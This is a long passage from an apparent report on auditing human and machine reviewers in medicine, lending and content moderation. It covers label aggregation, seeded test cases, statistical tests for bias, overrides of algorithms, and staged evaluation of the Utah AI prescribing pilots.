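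Many of the real radiologists resembled C. On average, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. Chan and colleagues estimated that differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. They think it was sensible for the less skilled radiologists to diagnose more patients with pneumonia, because these radiologists were more often unsure and a miss is worse than a false alarm.

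If a hospital ordered all its radiologists to diagnose at the same rate, C would therefore miss even more pneumonia. In the study's model, improving skill worked better than uniform guidelines. The 39% figure depends on that model, while the finding that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it requires only that they had comparable patients.

Skill can have several parts. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) models doctors who treat suspected urinary infections and can differ in how well they assess risk from a patient's history and how accurately they read a urine test. A doctor who misreads the test needs different training from one who skips the history.

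Strictness may be easier to change. In October 2021 PERFORMS offered British readers an optional set of cases about features that do not need a recall, and 317 readers took the ordinary test before and after it. Their recall rate was significantly lower afterwards. This is an improvement only if they still find the cancers. An average over all cases can also hide poor performance for some groups of patients, applicants or users, so performance needs to be tested separately for each group.

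### Estimating reliability and the true answer together

A panel can't judge every case. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces one solution to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated patients' true responses from several imperfect records. For moderation, their method works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each post as a provisional answer.
2. Use those answers to estimate how often each reviewer removes violations and how often each removes acceptable posts.
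3. Recalculate the probability that each post is a violation, giving more weight to the reliable reviewers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 10% of posts are violations. Dana removes 95% of violations and 2% of acceptable posts, while Emil and Farah each remove 60% of violations and 20% of acceptable posts. If Dana removes a post that Emil and Farah keep, a majority vote would keep it, even though it has a 57% chance of being a violation. Dana's verdict multiplies the odds of a violation by 47.5 (95 divided by 2). The other two verdicts each halve the odds, because Emil and Farah each keep 40% of violations and 80% of acceptable posts. Together, the three verdicts raise the odds from 1:9 to about 1.3:1.

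Facebook (2020) described a system of this kind called CLARA, which also uses machine scores as evidence. It requests another review only when its confidence in the answer is too low, as it might be at 57%. In practice, this required up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting.

The method needs at least three reviewers whose cases overlap, because when only two disagree, their verdicts alone don't show which one is wrong. It also assumes that, given the true answer, reviewers make mistakes independently of one another, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls a key assumption. If four of five reviewers wrongly believe that the rules ban all footage of weapons, the method will label such footage a violation and rate the fifth reviewer, the only one who is right, as the least accurate. Adding more posts will not correct these errors, and the method will assign higher probabilities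 to the wrong answers.

Difficult cases also violate the assumption, since many people get them wrong together. Facebook noticed this in its own data. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension that estimates each case's difficulty as well as each reviewer's ability. That helps with blurred images, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that most reviewers share. Seeded cases can correct it if their answers come from outside the group. Adding a machine trained on the same reviewers' verdicts would not help, because it would have learned the same mistake.

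### Mistakes and reasonable disagreement

Some departures from the reference answer are not mistakes. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* says that reviewers may judge the same post differently if a policy is not prescriptive enough, and describes regular audits to find such gaps. Panel members should vote separately before they discuss a case, so that any disagreement is visible. If five experts split three to two, neither answer should count against a reviewer.

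| Pattern in the audit | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer keeps getting one type of case wrong | A personal misunderstanding | Retrain that reviewer on that type |
| A reviewer's verdicts change on repeated cases | Fatigue, haste or a borderline case | Check the workload and how clear the cases are |
| Reviewers agree with each other but not with a united panel | Bad training or a shared belief | Retrain everyone and recheck past decisions |
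| Reviewers disagree, and the panel is united | A rule that only experts understand | Add examples to the guidelines |
| Reviewers and panel are both divided | A vague policy or an ambiguous case | Clarify the rule or get more information |
| The verdict fits what the screen displayed but is wrong | Missing data or a software fault | Fix the system |

Tian and colleagues combine kappa with the golden set in a similar way. Pinterest reviews its policy or training when kappa is low. High agreement on wrong answers suggests that reviewers share a misunderstanding.

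If the policy is vague, someone with authority should choose an interpretation and write it down. When Pinterest changes a policy, its experts relabel the golden set, and the company then scores reviewers only against the new labels. Comparing the old and new labels also shows which decisions the change affects.

Rewriting the rules can't make an ambiguous X-ray clearer. The radiologist may need another view, a further test or a repeat scan, and should be able to record the finding as uncertain. Similarly, a loan officer who can't tell whether an income is stable should ask for another document. An audit should give reviewers credit for recording uncertainty or asking for more evidence, because otherwise they will learn to guess.

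### Gaming and surveillance

Reviewers who can recognise seeded cases may do well on them while reviewing everything else carelessly. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport security officers rated 600 seeded X-rays. By their ratings, 34% had a visible flaw or depicted something unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items the software had placed among loose objects in a tray, but only 8% for items placed in a bag. Officers might learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons.

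Instant feedback can mislead reviewers. When an officer flags a bag, the airport's software immediately shows whether it inserted the threat. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who only ever see seeded threats may treat a bag as safe once they learn that the software inserted nothing. A platform could avoid this by giving feedback at the end of the week. It should also replace its seeded posts often, before moderators start to recognise them or share the answers.

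Checking also affects how people work. According to an NYU Stern report on outsourced moderation, disputes with quality-control staff take up moderators' time and attention and add to a rancorous atmosphere. A moderator who loses pay for every disagreement with a checker has a reason to guess what the checker would say, which raises agreement even where the checker is wrong. If only missed violations bring a penalty, a moderator's safest course is to remove every doubtful post.

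The organisation should tell reviewers that their queue contains seeded cases, without identifying them, and explain how it will use the scores. Reviewers should also be able to challenge a reference answer, since some are wrong, as in the fact-checking experiment. When a challenge succeeds, the organisation should correct the score of everyone who judged that case.

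## Testing reviewers for bias against groups

A loan officer who makes few mistakes overall may still hold immigrants to a higher standard than other applicants, or misjudge them more often. Comparing how often the officer approves each group can't establish either kind of bias.

### Why unequal rates prove little

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If 70% of one group and 50% of another are below that threshold, the approval rates will be 70% and 50%, even though the bank applied one standard to everyone. To approve 60% of each group instead, the bank would have to refuse some applicants below the threshold in the first group and accept some above it in the second.

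In medicine, equal diagnosis rates across groups can be a sign of error. Lupus, an autoimmune disease, is about nine times as common in American women as in men, according to figures cited in *Effect of race and sex on lupus diagnosis in primary care* (Howren, Tran and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who diagnosed it equally often in both sexes would misdiagnose many patients.

Researchers often test for bias by comparing similar people, such as applicants with the same income and credit score. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, point out that such a comparison misleads if it omits something the lender knew. Adjusting for too much can also mislead. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders avoid the neighbourhoods where minorities live. Comparing only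 applicants from the same neighbourhood will show no discrimination, because the lender discriminates through its choice of neighbourhood.

### The same case with a different applicant

The most direct test is to give reviewers cases that differ only in the group marker. Brock and De Haas (2021), in *Discriminatory Lending*, did this with 334 employees of a large Turkish bank. The employees judged real past applications from small businesses, each randomly presented as coming from a man or a woman.

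The employees approved men and women equally often, but they were 26% more likely to demand a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't, when the applicant was a woman. A test that counted only approvals would have missed this difference. Having to find a guarantor is a burden because the borrower risks a relationship with a relative or friend. In industries dominated by men, the gap in guarantor demands was 15 percentage points. The gap was concentrated among loans that the original borrowers had fully repaid, so the extra demands probably did little to protect the bank.

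Lipari and Sartarelli (2024), in *A comment on "Discriminatory Lending"*, reproduced the results from the same data. They estimated the overall gap at six percentage points and found that it depended partly on the type of loan, the employee's seniority and the city, so the gap might differ at another bank.

Howren and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,031 American primary care doctors. Each doctor read one description of a patient with lupus and named three likely diagnoses. The descriptions differed only in the patient's race and sex.

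| Patient described | Doctors who named lupus | New cases a year per 100,000 such people |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 72.2% | 30.5 |
| White woman | 68.0% | 5.3 |
| Black man | 60.1% | 2.1 |
| White man | 55.3% | 0.6 |

The doctors suspected lupus more often in groups where it is more common. That is partly reasonable, since the same fever and joint pain are more likely to mean lupus in those groups. (An American lender that treated women as riskier because of a group average would be breaking discrimination law, even if the average were correct.) The test shows that race and sex affected the diagnosis, but not whether the doctors gave them too much weight.

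Even when doctors use averages reasonably, they leave more white men with lupus undiagnosed. A blood test for certain antibodies could catch many of these cases, but only 53% of the doctors who hadn't thought of lupus ordered it, compared with 79% of those who had. A hospital could recommend the test for anyone with these symptoms, so that testing no longer depends on whether the patient looks like a typical lupus patient.

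An organisation can put matched cases into its reviewers' ordinary queues, as it does with other seeded cases. Each reviewer should see only one version of a case, or they may notice the test. The test needs many judgements. If a bank's reviewers demand a guarantor from 23% of men and 29% of women, it needs roughly 830 judgements of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

Anyone testing reviewers for bias should also choose their comparisons in advance. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* made 108 comparisons between racial and ethnic groups for its text-only models. GPT-5 showed no significant differences, and two other models showed a few small ones. At the usual 5% standard, about five of 108 comparisons would look significant by chance even if no real differences existed.

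### Comparing reviewers who get the same mix of cases

If software assigns real applications at random, each loan officer gets a similar mix of applicants from each group. Suppose two officers each approve 70% of group A, but one approves 60% of group B and the other 45%. Chance differences between their applicants would rarely produce a 15-point gap if each officer had reviewed 200 people from group B, but easily could if each had reviewed only 50.

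This comparison shows that the officers treat group B differently from each other, but not which of them is right. The officer who is stricter with group B may be biased against it, or the more generous one may be biased in its favour. If every officer has the same prejudice, the comparison won't reveal it. The comparison works best for officers who are about equally strict overall, because a stricter standard can widen or narrow the gap between groups even when an officer applies it to everyone.

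### Why repayment rates can mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which looks at how decisions turn out. If a lender demands more of group B, the members of group B who get loans should repay more often than other borrowers. The test doesn't require any information about what the loan officer saw.

A simple example shows its flaw. A lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. Half of the approved borrowers in group A have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 8%. In group B, the risks are 6% and 9%.

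| | Group A | Group B | Group B with a stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk the lender accepts | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Risks of approved borrowers | 2% and 8% | 6% and 9% | 6% |
| Average default rate | 5% | 7.5% | 6% |

Group B's default rate is higher, so the outcome test suggests that the lender favours group B, although the lender applied the same standard to both groups. In the last column, the lender discriminates against group B by refusing group B applicants whose risk of default is above 7%. Group B still defaults more often than group A, so the test still wrongly suggests that the lender favours group B.

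The average includes people who were never close to refusal, such as the borrowers with a 2% risk, but only cases near the lender's threshold show where that threshold is. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) used records of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the problem can make test results misleading in practice.

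Gaebler and Goel show that combining two weak tests, one comparing approval rates and one comparing repayment rates, can help detect bias. Suppose group B has a lower approval rate than group A, but its borrowers repay more often. Under a single standard, a lower-risk group would normally have both more approvals and better repayment, so group B must face a higher standard. If only one of the two signs appears, the test is inconclusive.

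The argument assumes that group B's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the estimated chance of repayment rises. This assumption can fail if one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's. In one of Gaebler and Goel's invented examples, a lender applies the same standard to two groups and approves 38% of one and 50% of the other. The approved borrowers repay at rates of 67% and 62%, respectively, so the combined test would wrongly indicate discrimination. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in real data on lending, law school and criminal justice.

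In moderation, an outcome test has to use a panel's verdict. If the panel shares the moderators' prejudice, the test won't reveal it.

### The applicants who only just got a loan

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, found a way to examine the cases near the threshold. They studied a British company that made loans of a few hundred pounds at interest rates averaging more than 600% a year. The data covered 45,507 first-time applications reviewed by 254 loan examiners. A rotation system assigned each applicant to one of the examiners on duty, except that immigrants went to examiners of the same background.

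The method works because some examiners were more lenient than others. Suppose 1,000 immigrants go to a strict examiner who lends to 600 of them, and another 1,000 go to a lenient one who lends to 700. Because the two groups are alike, the extra 100 loans go to people on the borderline. If the lender earns £160,000 from the strict examiner's borrowers and £230,000 from the lenient one's, the borderline loans earn £700 each on average. The lender can repeat the calculation for applicants born in Britain. If their borderline loans earn only £200 each, the examiners are demanding more of immigrants.

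The real results were close to this example. Borderline loans to British-born applicants earned £197 on average, and those to immigrants earned £570 more. Borderline loans to older applicants earned £348 more than those to younger ones. There was no clear difference between men and women.

An ordinary comparison of average profits, adjusted for applicants' characteristics, gave gaps of only £102 for immigrants and £88 for older people. It also wrongly suggested bias against women.

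Dobbie and colleagues think the cause was the examiners' pay. Examiners earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with defaults in the first few months. But the company made most of its profit from customers who kept borrowing over the next year or two. Immigrants and older people were more likely to miss early payments than other customers who were equally profitable in the long run, so even an examiner with no prejudice would lose money by lending to them.

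If this explanation is right, borderline applicants from every group should default early at about the same rate. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. Older borderline applicants were 14 percentage points less likely to default early, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35 points less likely to 6 points more likely. The results therefore do not rule out some prejudice as well.

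The examiners' choices are more convincing evidence. The second most lenient fifth of examiners refused 8.5 more applicants in every 100 than the most lenient fifth. This lowered the default rate by 2.3 percentage points but also profit by £29 per applicant. Refusing people at random would have been better for long-run profit. The examiners were evidently good at avoiding the early defaults that reduced their bonus but poor at finding the most profitable customers.

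The method works only if lenient and strict examiners rank applicants in roughly the same order, so that the lenient ones approve applicants further down the same list. It also measures bias by the lender's profit, but at these interest rates, some applicants the examiners refused may have been better off without the loan.

### An experiment with a fair and a discriminatory machine

The tests so far measure bias in people. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased machine, as European lawmakers hope they will. Most of the team worked at the European Commission's research centre.

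They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". For the hiring scenario, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. For the lending scenario, they received a small sum that tripled in value, and chose how much of it to send back. Gaudeul and colleagues then trained machines to predict who would do well. The discriminatory machines used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair machines left out gender and nationality.

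Each of 1,411 personnel and banking professionals from the two countries saw 12 pairs of applicants in the summer of 2023 and chose one person from each pair. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The participants were in three groups.

| Help from a machine | Participants | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
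| Fair machine | 474 | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Discriminatory machine | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Participants followed the discriminatory machine as readily as the fair one, even though the instructions warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Neither machine had much influence. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the machine.

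The fair machine reduced gender bias, which in this experiment was a bias against men, but it did not reduce nationality bias, the participants' tendency to prefer applicants from their own country. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups, so the machines did not change this effect.

The task was artificial. Participants had to pick one person from each pair, whereas a loan officer can approve or refuse both. They saw six facts about each applicant and couldn't ask questions. They earned about €4 to €6, nobody got a real job or loan, and adding up numbers is unlike most work. They also stated their preferences about gender and nationality just before choosing, which may have made both seem more relevant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a warning doesn't make people resist a biased machine than of how biased a real bank would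 be.

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the participants, who said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. These participants wanted better guidance on when to override a machine.

### Overrides by group and direction

A lender can test its model for fairness and still make unfair decisions, because loan officers may override the model differently for different groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have the same risks, and the model approves 600 people in each.

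| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 600 | 600 |
| Refusals that officers turn into approvals | 80 | 20 |
| Approvals that officers turn into refusals | 20 | 80 |
| All overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Final approvals | 660 | 540 |

The officers' override rate is 10% for both groups, but their overrides have created a gap of 12 percentage points between the groups. Checking only the override rate would miss this gap. To find it, the lender has to count approvals changed to denials separately from denials changed to approvals.

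Testing for bias also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many lenders don't record race. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an American online lender, used estimated probabilities instead. An applicant with a 70% chance of being Black and a 30% chance of being white would count as 0.7 of a Black applicant and 0.3 of a white one. These estimates are good enough for an average over thousands of people, but not for judging one officer's decision about one applicant.

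The next step is to find out which overrides were right. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows a useful way to do this. Clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the machine's in 499 cases. They accepted the machine's answer in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 32% of the time. A hospital could calculate the same rates for each group of patients. Because of selective labels, a lender can do so only for overrides in which officers approved loans the machine had refused.

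The best field evidence on overrides by group comes from outside the three sectors, and the findings are mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an analysis of staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and staff narrowed it to 9%. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also found smaller gaps when staff used an algorithm than when the algorithm decided alone, though the results for the algorithm alone were calculated rather than observed.

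In criminal courts, discretion has had the opposite effect. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race helped predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. In both fields, a change in the gap, like any comparison of rates, doesn't show which of the changed decisions were correct.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on medical diagnosis. Fifty American doctors watched an actor describe chest pain and answered four questions, then could change their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script.

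| Correct answers | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points for both patients, so the advice left the existing gap between them largely unchanged. With 25 doctors per patient and only one medical case, the trial could have missed a fairly large difference in how doctors revised their answers. The doctors were more accurate with the Black woman, whereas an earlier study using the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that a researcher's presence on the video call may have made the doctors more careful.

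### Dialect, language and the labels that train the next machine

In moderation, the way a person writes can signal their group, even to a reviewer who knows nothing else about them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence on African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In research by Sap and colleagues, models trained on standard collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. People labelling the tweets were significantly less likely to mark them as offensive when they learned which dialect the writer was probably using.

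Later work by the same researchers found that people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A platform therefore has to check both the content by members of a group that it removes and the content about them that it leaves up. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation software removed too much in some cases and too little in others.

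A platform can adapt the matched-case test by asking fluent speakers to write the same message in two dialects or languages. Literal translation may change how serious a message is, since a mild insult in Polish may be a serious one in English. The speakers may also disagree about the right moderation decision. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) is about slurs that the people they target have reclaimed, and it reports that attitudes to these slurs vary within and between communities in ways that automated moderation does not capture.

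A machine trained on reviewers' past verdicts will learn their bias. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 4% of acceptable posts in standard English and 8% in African American English. A machine that predicted their verdicts perfectly would make the same mistakes, but it would score 100% if the platform tested it against those verdicts.

According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, models trained mostly on pictures of light skin do worse on darker skin, and so do the dermatologists who label the pictures. Adding more pictures of dark skin would help less than expected if their labels were wrong. A hospital could use biopsy results as labels where it has them. Similarly, a social media platform could have people who know a dialect relabel a sample of posts written in it before training the next model.

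Lenders can avoid copying officers' verdicts directly by training on repayment or profit, although the selective-labels problem remains.

### After a test finds bias

The remedy for bias depends on its cause. If reviewers lose money by treating a group fairly, the organisation should change their incentives before it trains them. The British lender would have had trouble paying examiners for long-run profit, because 62% of them left within six months. It could have based the bonus on each loan's predicted long-run profit instead, though nobody has tested this there. At the Chinese lender that brought back its loan officers, a new way of evaluating them may have reduced home-town favouritism.

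Hiding group markers works best when the decision doesn't need them. Dobbie and colleagues calculated that a machine refusing 8.5 more applicants in every 100 could have raised profit by £38 per applicant using all the data, and by £33 without nationality, age and gender. The difference was larger in the Commission experiment, where the fair lending machine was 84.5% accurate and the discriminatory one 91.7%, though these figures come from only 528 people and weren't checked on a separate test set. Hiding a marker can also do harm, since a doctor often needs to know a patient's sex, and the people labelling tweets did better when they knew the dialect.

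If the machine is the source of the bias, changing how it presents its output may help. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without a machine, but when a biased machine recommended what to do, they called the police more often for African American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the machine only flagged a feature of the case. People might also ignore good advice when it is presented as a flag, so an organisation should measure accuracy as well as bias before switching to flags.

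There is less evidence for retraining. In the Turkish experiment, bias was strongest among young and inexperienced staff. In industries dominated by women, it disappeared among officers with about 20 years' experience, but in industries dominated by men, experience made little difference. This suggests that practice alone won't remove a strong stereotype. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, sensibly recommends giving reviewers data on their own decisions and possible biases, but the experiment didn't test this.

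A vague policy leaves more room for bias. The Turkish bank could write down when a loan needs a guarantor, for example above a certain amount or below a certain credit score, and require a second signature for exceptions. This would limit the officers' discretion only where the test found a problem. Removing all discretion could increase bias if the model itself is unfair, as the child protection cases suggest. After changing the policy, the bank should repeat the matched-case test and also compare loan sizes and interest rates, in case officers who can no longer demand a guarantor start offering women worse terms.

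## Testing a design and changing the machine's authority

An organisation may know how accurate its machine and its reviewers are separately but not how well they will work together. It can find out by testing the design in five stages, each closer to ordinary use than the last.

### From old cases to live ones

1. Retrospective test. The organisation runs the machine on old cases with known answers. This is quick, harms nobody and weeds out bad machines. But new cases may differ from old ones, selective labels may distort the answers, and no reviewer responds to the output.

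2. Silent running. The machine scores live cases alongside current practice, and nobody sees or acts on the result. This reveals missing data, software faults and the number of cases that would fall into the referral band. It was at this stage that Google's mammography program turned out to need new thresholds in Britain. Silent running still can't show how reviewers would respond to the machine.

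3. Randomised comparison. Chance decides which design handles each case. This gives the best evidence that a design caused a difference in accuracy, cost or delay, but most trials are too small to catch rare disasters and too short to catch a loss of skill.

4. Staged release. The machine gets a few sites or the easiest cases, then more as evidence accumulates. Larger numbers expose rarer errors. Without a comparison group, though, nobody can be sure whether the machine or something else caused a change.

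5. Monitoring. Checks continue for as long as the machine is in use, because cases, reviewers and software all change. They reveal only the kinds of error that someone looks for.

Silent running takes less expert time than it may seem, because experts need to judge only the cases on which the machine and the reviewers disagree to learn which is more accurate. If they disagree on 60 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an expert panel sides with the machine on 36 of them, the machine makes 12 fewer errors than the reviewers. To count the errors that both make, the panel also has to check some cases on which they agree.

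Neither of the first two stages shows how accurate the person and machine will be together. In this invented example, the pair is more accurate when it includes the less accurate machine.

| Of 1,000 cases | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone is right | 900 | 920 |
| Machine errors that reviewers correct | 60 of 100 | 10 of 80 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override | 20 | 20 |
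| Final decisions that are right | 940 | 910 |

Machine A might make mistakes that are obvious to a person, such as reading a pacemaker as a tumour, while machine B might make mistakes on images that people also find hard.

### Comparing whole designs

A full comparison has four groups: people alone, the machine alone, assisted people and selective automation. Most trials, including MASAI, have fewer.

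An organisation needs about 3,200 cases per design to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a design that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 92% of the time, if each case is randomly assigned on its own. Reviewers who switch between designs may apply what they learned from the machine under one design to the other, so it is often better to assign each reviewer to a single design. This takes more cases, because one unusually good reviewer can raise the measured accuracy of a whole group. If each reviewer judges 200 cases and 1% of the variation in accuracy comes from differences between reviewers, each design needs about 9,600 cases and 48 reviewers.

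Platforms should randomise accounts rather than posts, because a spammer whose posts go to both designs can learn which wording gets through. A hospital can estimate how the machine would perform alone by recording its decisions without acting on them, though it won't have biopsy results for women whom only the machine would have recalled. A lender can let the machine decide alone for a real group of applicants, as the car lender did.

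The organisation should judge every group's decisions against the same reference answers, provided by people who don't know which design made each decision. It should also record reviewers' hours and the time to a decision, since a small gain in accuracy may not justify a long queue.

### Finding the missing outcomes

Selective labels leave gaps in the evidence at every stage, and there are three main remedies.

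| | Medicine | Lending | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on a small random share | Give some cleared patients an extra reading or scan | Lend to some applicants who would otherwise get a refusal | Review some posts that the machine left up |
| Compare randomly assigned reviewers | Compare radiologists who recall many patients with those who recall few | Compare lenient and strict loan officers | Seldom needed, since a person can review any post |
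| Follow cases for longer | Check cancer registries for about two years | Track loans to the end, and refused applicants' loans from other lenders | No later event settles most cases |

Checking a random share of cases is easiest to justify in moderation, where it takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, although reading private messages to do so would invade users' privacy. In medicine, a random biopsy would be indefensible. An extra reading of a mammogram is harmless but inefficient. Of 10,000 women like those MASAI's radiologists cleared, only about 16 would be diagnosed with cancer within two years, and a second radiologist would spot only some of those cancers.

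In lending, the random share costs money. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns $2,000 and a default costs $8,000. A lender that made 500 loans to applicants with an estimated 30% risk of default would lose about $500,000 and learn their true default rate to within about four percentage points. It would lose only about $100,000 on 500 loans to applicants with an estimated risk of 22%, just above the break-even point of 20%.

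The borrowers take a risk too. If the 30% estimate is right, 150 of the 500 will default and may lose their cars. The lender should keep these loans small and leave out anyone who clearly couldn't afford the payments, so it will learn nothing about those people.

Comparing lenient and strict officers requires no extra loans, but it provides no evidence about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses. The comparison also stops working once a single machine with a fixed threshold replaces the officers. The lender can restore some of the variation in strictness by randomly choosing the highest acceptable risk for each applicant, for example 18% or 22%. Two similar applicants may then get different decisions by chance, as they already did when they were assigned to different officers by chance.

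Long follow-up is the least intrusive remedy and the slowest. Its results can be ambiguous, because a cancer found after 20 months may have been invisible at the screening, and a refused applicant who repays another lender may have had a smaller loan there. The organisation may also have replaced the machine by the time the results are in.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine has made no serious errors in 100 cases. If its true rate of serious errors were 3%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The record is therefore evidence against a rate much above 3%, but it is consistent with any lower rate. In general, after n cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n.

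| Cases without a serious error | The true rate could be as high as | Serious errors at that rate in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true error rate may be far below the limit. But Fortune (2026) reports that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warned that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale, and a few hundred cases without a serious error can't rule out a small rate. A single serious error in 500 cases would raise the limit from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

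The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed an error, that future cases will resemble the tested ones, and that the software stays the same.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin, such as creams, and excludes severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

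Leib (2026), in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, gives a slightly different schedule. Two physicians approve the first prescriptions, and the last stage has a monthly review of a 10% sample. Before each new stage, the app must reach 95% agreement with physicians and have caused no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

If physicians find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after the first 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. These limits apply only to errors that the physicians would recognise. "No serious adverse events" is a weaker test of the app, because in the first stage a physician should stop a dangerous prescription before the patient gets it, so the absence of harm depends on both the app and the physicians. Only about 400 of the first 500 patients use a prescription that nobody has checked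 beforehand, so even if none of them has a serious adverse event, the rate could still be about 0.75%. To judge the app itself, the state should count the serious mistakes that physicians stopped.

With only 100 prescriptions, the 95% target is also a rough test. An app that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of passing. An app with a true rate of 96%, roughly what the company reports from earlier cases, has a 21% chance of failing.

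The final stage is the weakest at finding rare errors. If the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 200 contains a serious error and a physician checks 100 of them, the physician will find none of the serious errors in six months out of ten. Leib reports that a physician will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation, and those are more likely to contain mistakes.

### Utah's renewal pilot

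Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

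Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the patient numbers apply to each group of medicines, so the first stage would cover 250 patients per group. That would be a much better test than 250 patients in total, which would average between one and two patients per medicine. With so few patients, a clean record would be almost no evidence about any particular drug.

Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a retrospective test in which its AI and clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The urgent-care result is not a reliable guide to renewals because the tasks differ.

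The company also reports 97% agreement, which includes cases where a second physician agreed with the AI after the first had asked for more information. Only disagreements went to a second physician, so this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer method would also send a second physician some of the cases where the first agreed with the AI.

The physicians based their verdicts on the information that the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites a JAMA Internal Medicine article that found no public sign that the system has access to laboratory results, though some of the medicines require blood tests for safe use. A physician who works from the same incomplete record can agree with the AI when both are wrong. The American College of Physicians (ACP) says more broadly that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe to use independently. The state could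 have some reviewers work from patients' full medical records and check whether they agree with the AI less often.

By the end of September, the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and in 13 renewals two physicians had both disagreed with it over safety. If all 13 were among the completed requests, such disagreements occurred in more than 2% of them. This figure measures disagreement over safety, not serious harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, Doctronic itself rated the disagreements reported by then as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

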